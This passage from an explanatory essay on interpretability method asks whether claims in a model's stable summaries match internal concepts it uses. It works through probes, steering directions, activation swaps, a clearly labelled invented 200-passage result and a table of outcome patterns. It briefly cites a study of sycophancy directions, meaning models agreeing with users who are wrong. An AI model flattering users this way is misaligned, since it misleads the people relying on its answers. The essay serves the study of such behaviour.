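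*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) similarly found that the directions that changed a model's stated willingness to take risks differed from those that changed its choices. The directions that changed choices worked largely through cues about quantity, such as a tendency to choose larger amounts. A direction can therefore affect a task without affecting the intended concept, which is another reason to swap the letters in the pharmacy question.

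#### An invented result on 200 passages

Suppose the researcher tests 200 new passages about costly precautions, all of which the unaltered model summarises and matches correctly. The intervention removes the claim of harm from 120 summaries and reverses 30 answers on the matching task. An intervention of the same size in a random direction removes the claim from 10 summaries and reverses 8 answers.

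After we subtract the random changes, the direction affects 110 summaries (55 per cent) and 22 answers (11 per cent). The standard errors are about 4 and 3 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain either effect. But if other random directions changed as many as 28 answers, we could no longer distinguish this direction's effect on the task from that of a random one.

The direction affects the report far more than it affects the task. This supports the claim that the model uses the representation when it writes summaries, but only weakly supports the claim that it uses the same representation for other purposes.

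Before drawing that conclusion, the researcher should find out how many task answers could be changed at all. One way is to replace all of the passage's activations with those of its partner. Suppose this changes 160 more summaries and 142 more answers than suitable control swaps do. The single direction then accounts for 110 of the 160 possible changes to the summaries, or 69 per cent, but only 22 of the 142 possible changes to the answers, or 15 per cent. The model must be relying mostly on something else for the task.

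Suppose instead that the full replacement changes only 32 answers, so that the direction's 22 are also 69 per cent of the possible changes. The low number is then probably due to the intervention, which may have let information from the passage reach the question by another route, such as the earlier layers. The original figures of 120 and 30 are the same in both cases, so they cannot distinguish a representation used mainly for reports from one that both tasks use.

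### What each pattern of results would support

In this table, a claim is "stable" if it reliably appears in settled summaries and still depends on the source. An effect counts only if it is clearly larger than the effect of the control directions and the answer to the unrelated question doesn't change.

| Stable? | Decodable? | Changes the summary? | Changes the task? | What the pattern supports |
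|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | No | No evidence of a match. The model may have copied the claim from the passage, or the methods may have missed its representation. |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | The activations contain the information. The model may not use it, or may have a backup. |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The model uses the representation to write summaries. |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | The model uses the concept, but the summary reaches the same claim by another route. |
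| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The summary names a concept that the model uses for at least two purposes. |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | The model uses the content in a form that the probe can't read, or the intervention has created an artificial effect. |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | The model uses a concept that its summaries don't reliably report. |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | The model uses the concept in both tasks, but something else, such as the prompt, decides whether it reaches the final summary. |

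Published studies of other tasks show several of these patterns. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found a signal in a Gemma model for whether an earlier gain or loss had become final. A probe could detect the signal on new prompts, but steering along it did not reliably change the model's next risky choice. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) is closer to the bridge example. Probes could identify from the activations which of two events caused the other, even when the model's yes or no answer did not reflect this.

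Even the most favourable pattern would rest on only two tasks. A sceptic could say that matching cases is a kind of summarising, since the model has to find the gist of the passage first. Asking the model whether a factory should recall a heater would be a better third task, because the model would have to apply the concept to a decision.

The researcher should also check that the direction is specific. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found separate directions for agreeing with a user who is right and agreeing with one who is wrong. Steering against the first reduced agreement with users who were right but had little effect on sycophancy. Steering against a direction for costly precautions should likewise have little effect on how the model handles stories about ordinary accidents. If it makes the model overlook every kind of harm, the direction represents something broader than the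 summary describes.

### What would count against a natural abstraction

The idea behind stable summaries would suffer most if settled claims were no more likely than dropped ones to match concepts the model uses. Suppose that 5 of the 20 settled claims have directions that change both the summary and how the model does the task, and so do 5 of the 20 claims that dropped out. Knowing which claims settled would then not help identify the concepts the model uses, even though it uses some of them. This would be stronger evidence against using summaries to find natural abstractions than against the natural abstraction hypothesis itself.

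If a direction found from drug recalls had no effect on stories about bridges, and a direction found from stories about bridges had no effect on drug recalls, the model would seem to represent the two topics separately, with no general representation. That would be evidence against the hypothesis. Steele and colleagues found that directions trained to control one kind of context, such as what a character believes, also controlled others, such as fiction and the past. So a failure to transfer between recalls and bridges would be evidence about these concepts, and would not simply mean that models never share representations between contexts.

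If the hypothesis is right, different models should also arrive at similar concepts. Sadeghi and Becker tested a version of this by fitting linear maps between the activations of three models on neutral text, then using the maps to transfer directions from one model to another. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Transferred steering directions kept less of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, although nine of these were inconclusive by criteria the researchers had set in advance. Models may therefore be more similar in how a concept can be detected in their activations than in how they use it. If so, a study that compared only probes would overstate the similarity.

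If several capable models summarised the bridge passage in the same way but used different distinctions in the second task, that would be evidence against a shared concept. For example, one model might match cases by who is left worse off, and another by whether an official gave the order. Transferring a direction from one model to the other might then change the summary in both models but the task answer in only one.

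A single failed direction would be much weaker evidence, because the hypothesis doesn't require a concept to have a direction. The researcher could search for a larger set of directions with Distributed Alignment Search, but a search that is too flexible will always succeed. Steele and colleagues and Grant and colleagues both cite a result that researchers can align any network with any algorithm if the method of matching activations to variables is unrestricted enough. The search should therefore use only a few linear directions, and those directions should work on topics that weren't used to find them.

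Success in every model would also have another possible explanation. The models learned from much of the same human writing, in which people often complain about precautions that do more harm than good. They could share the concept because people write about it, whether or not the structure of the world favours it.
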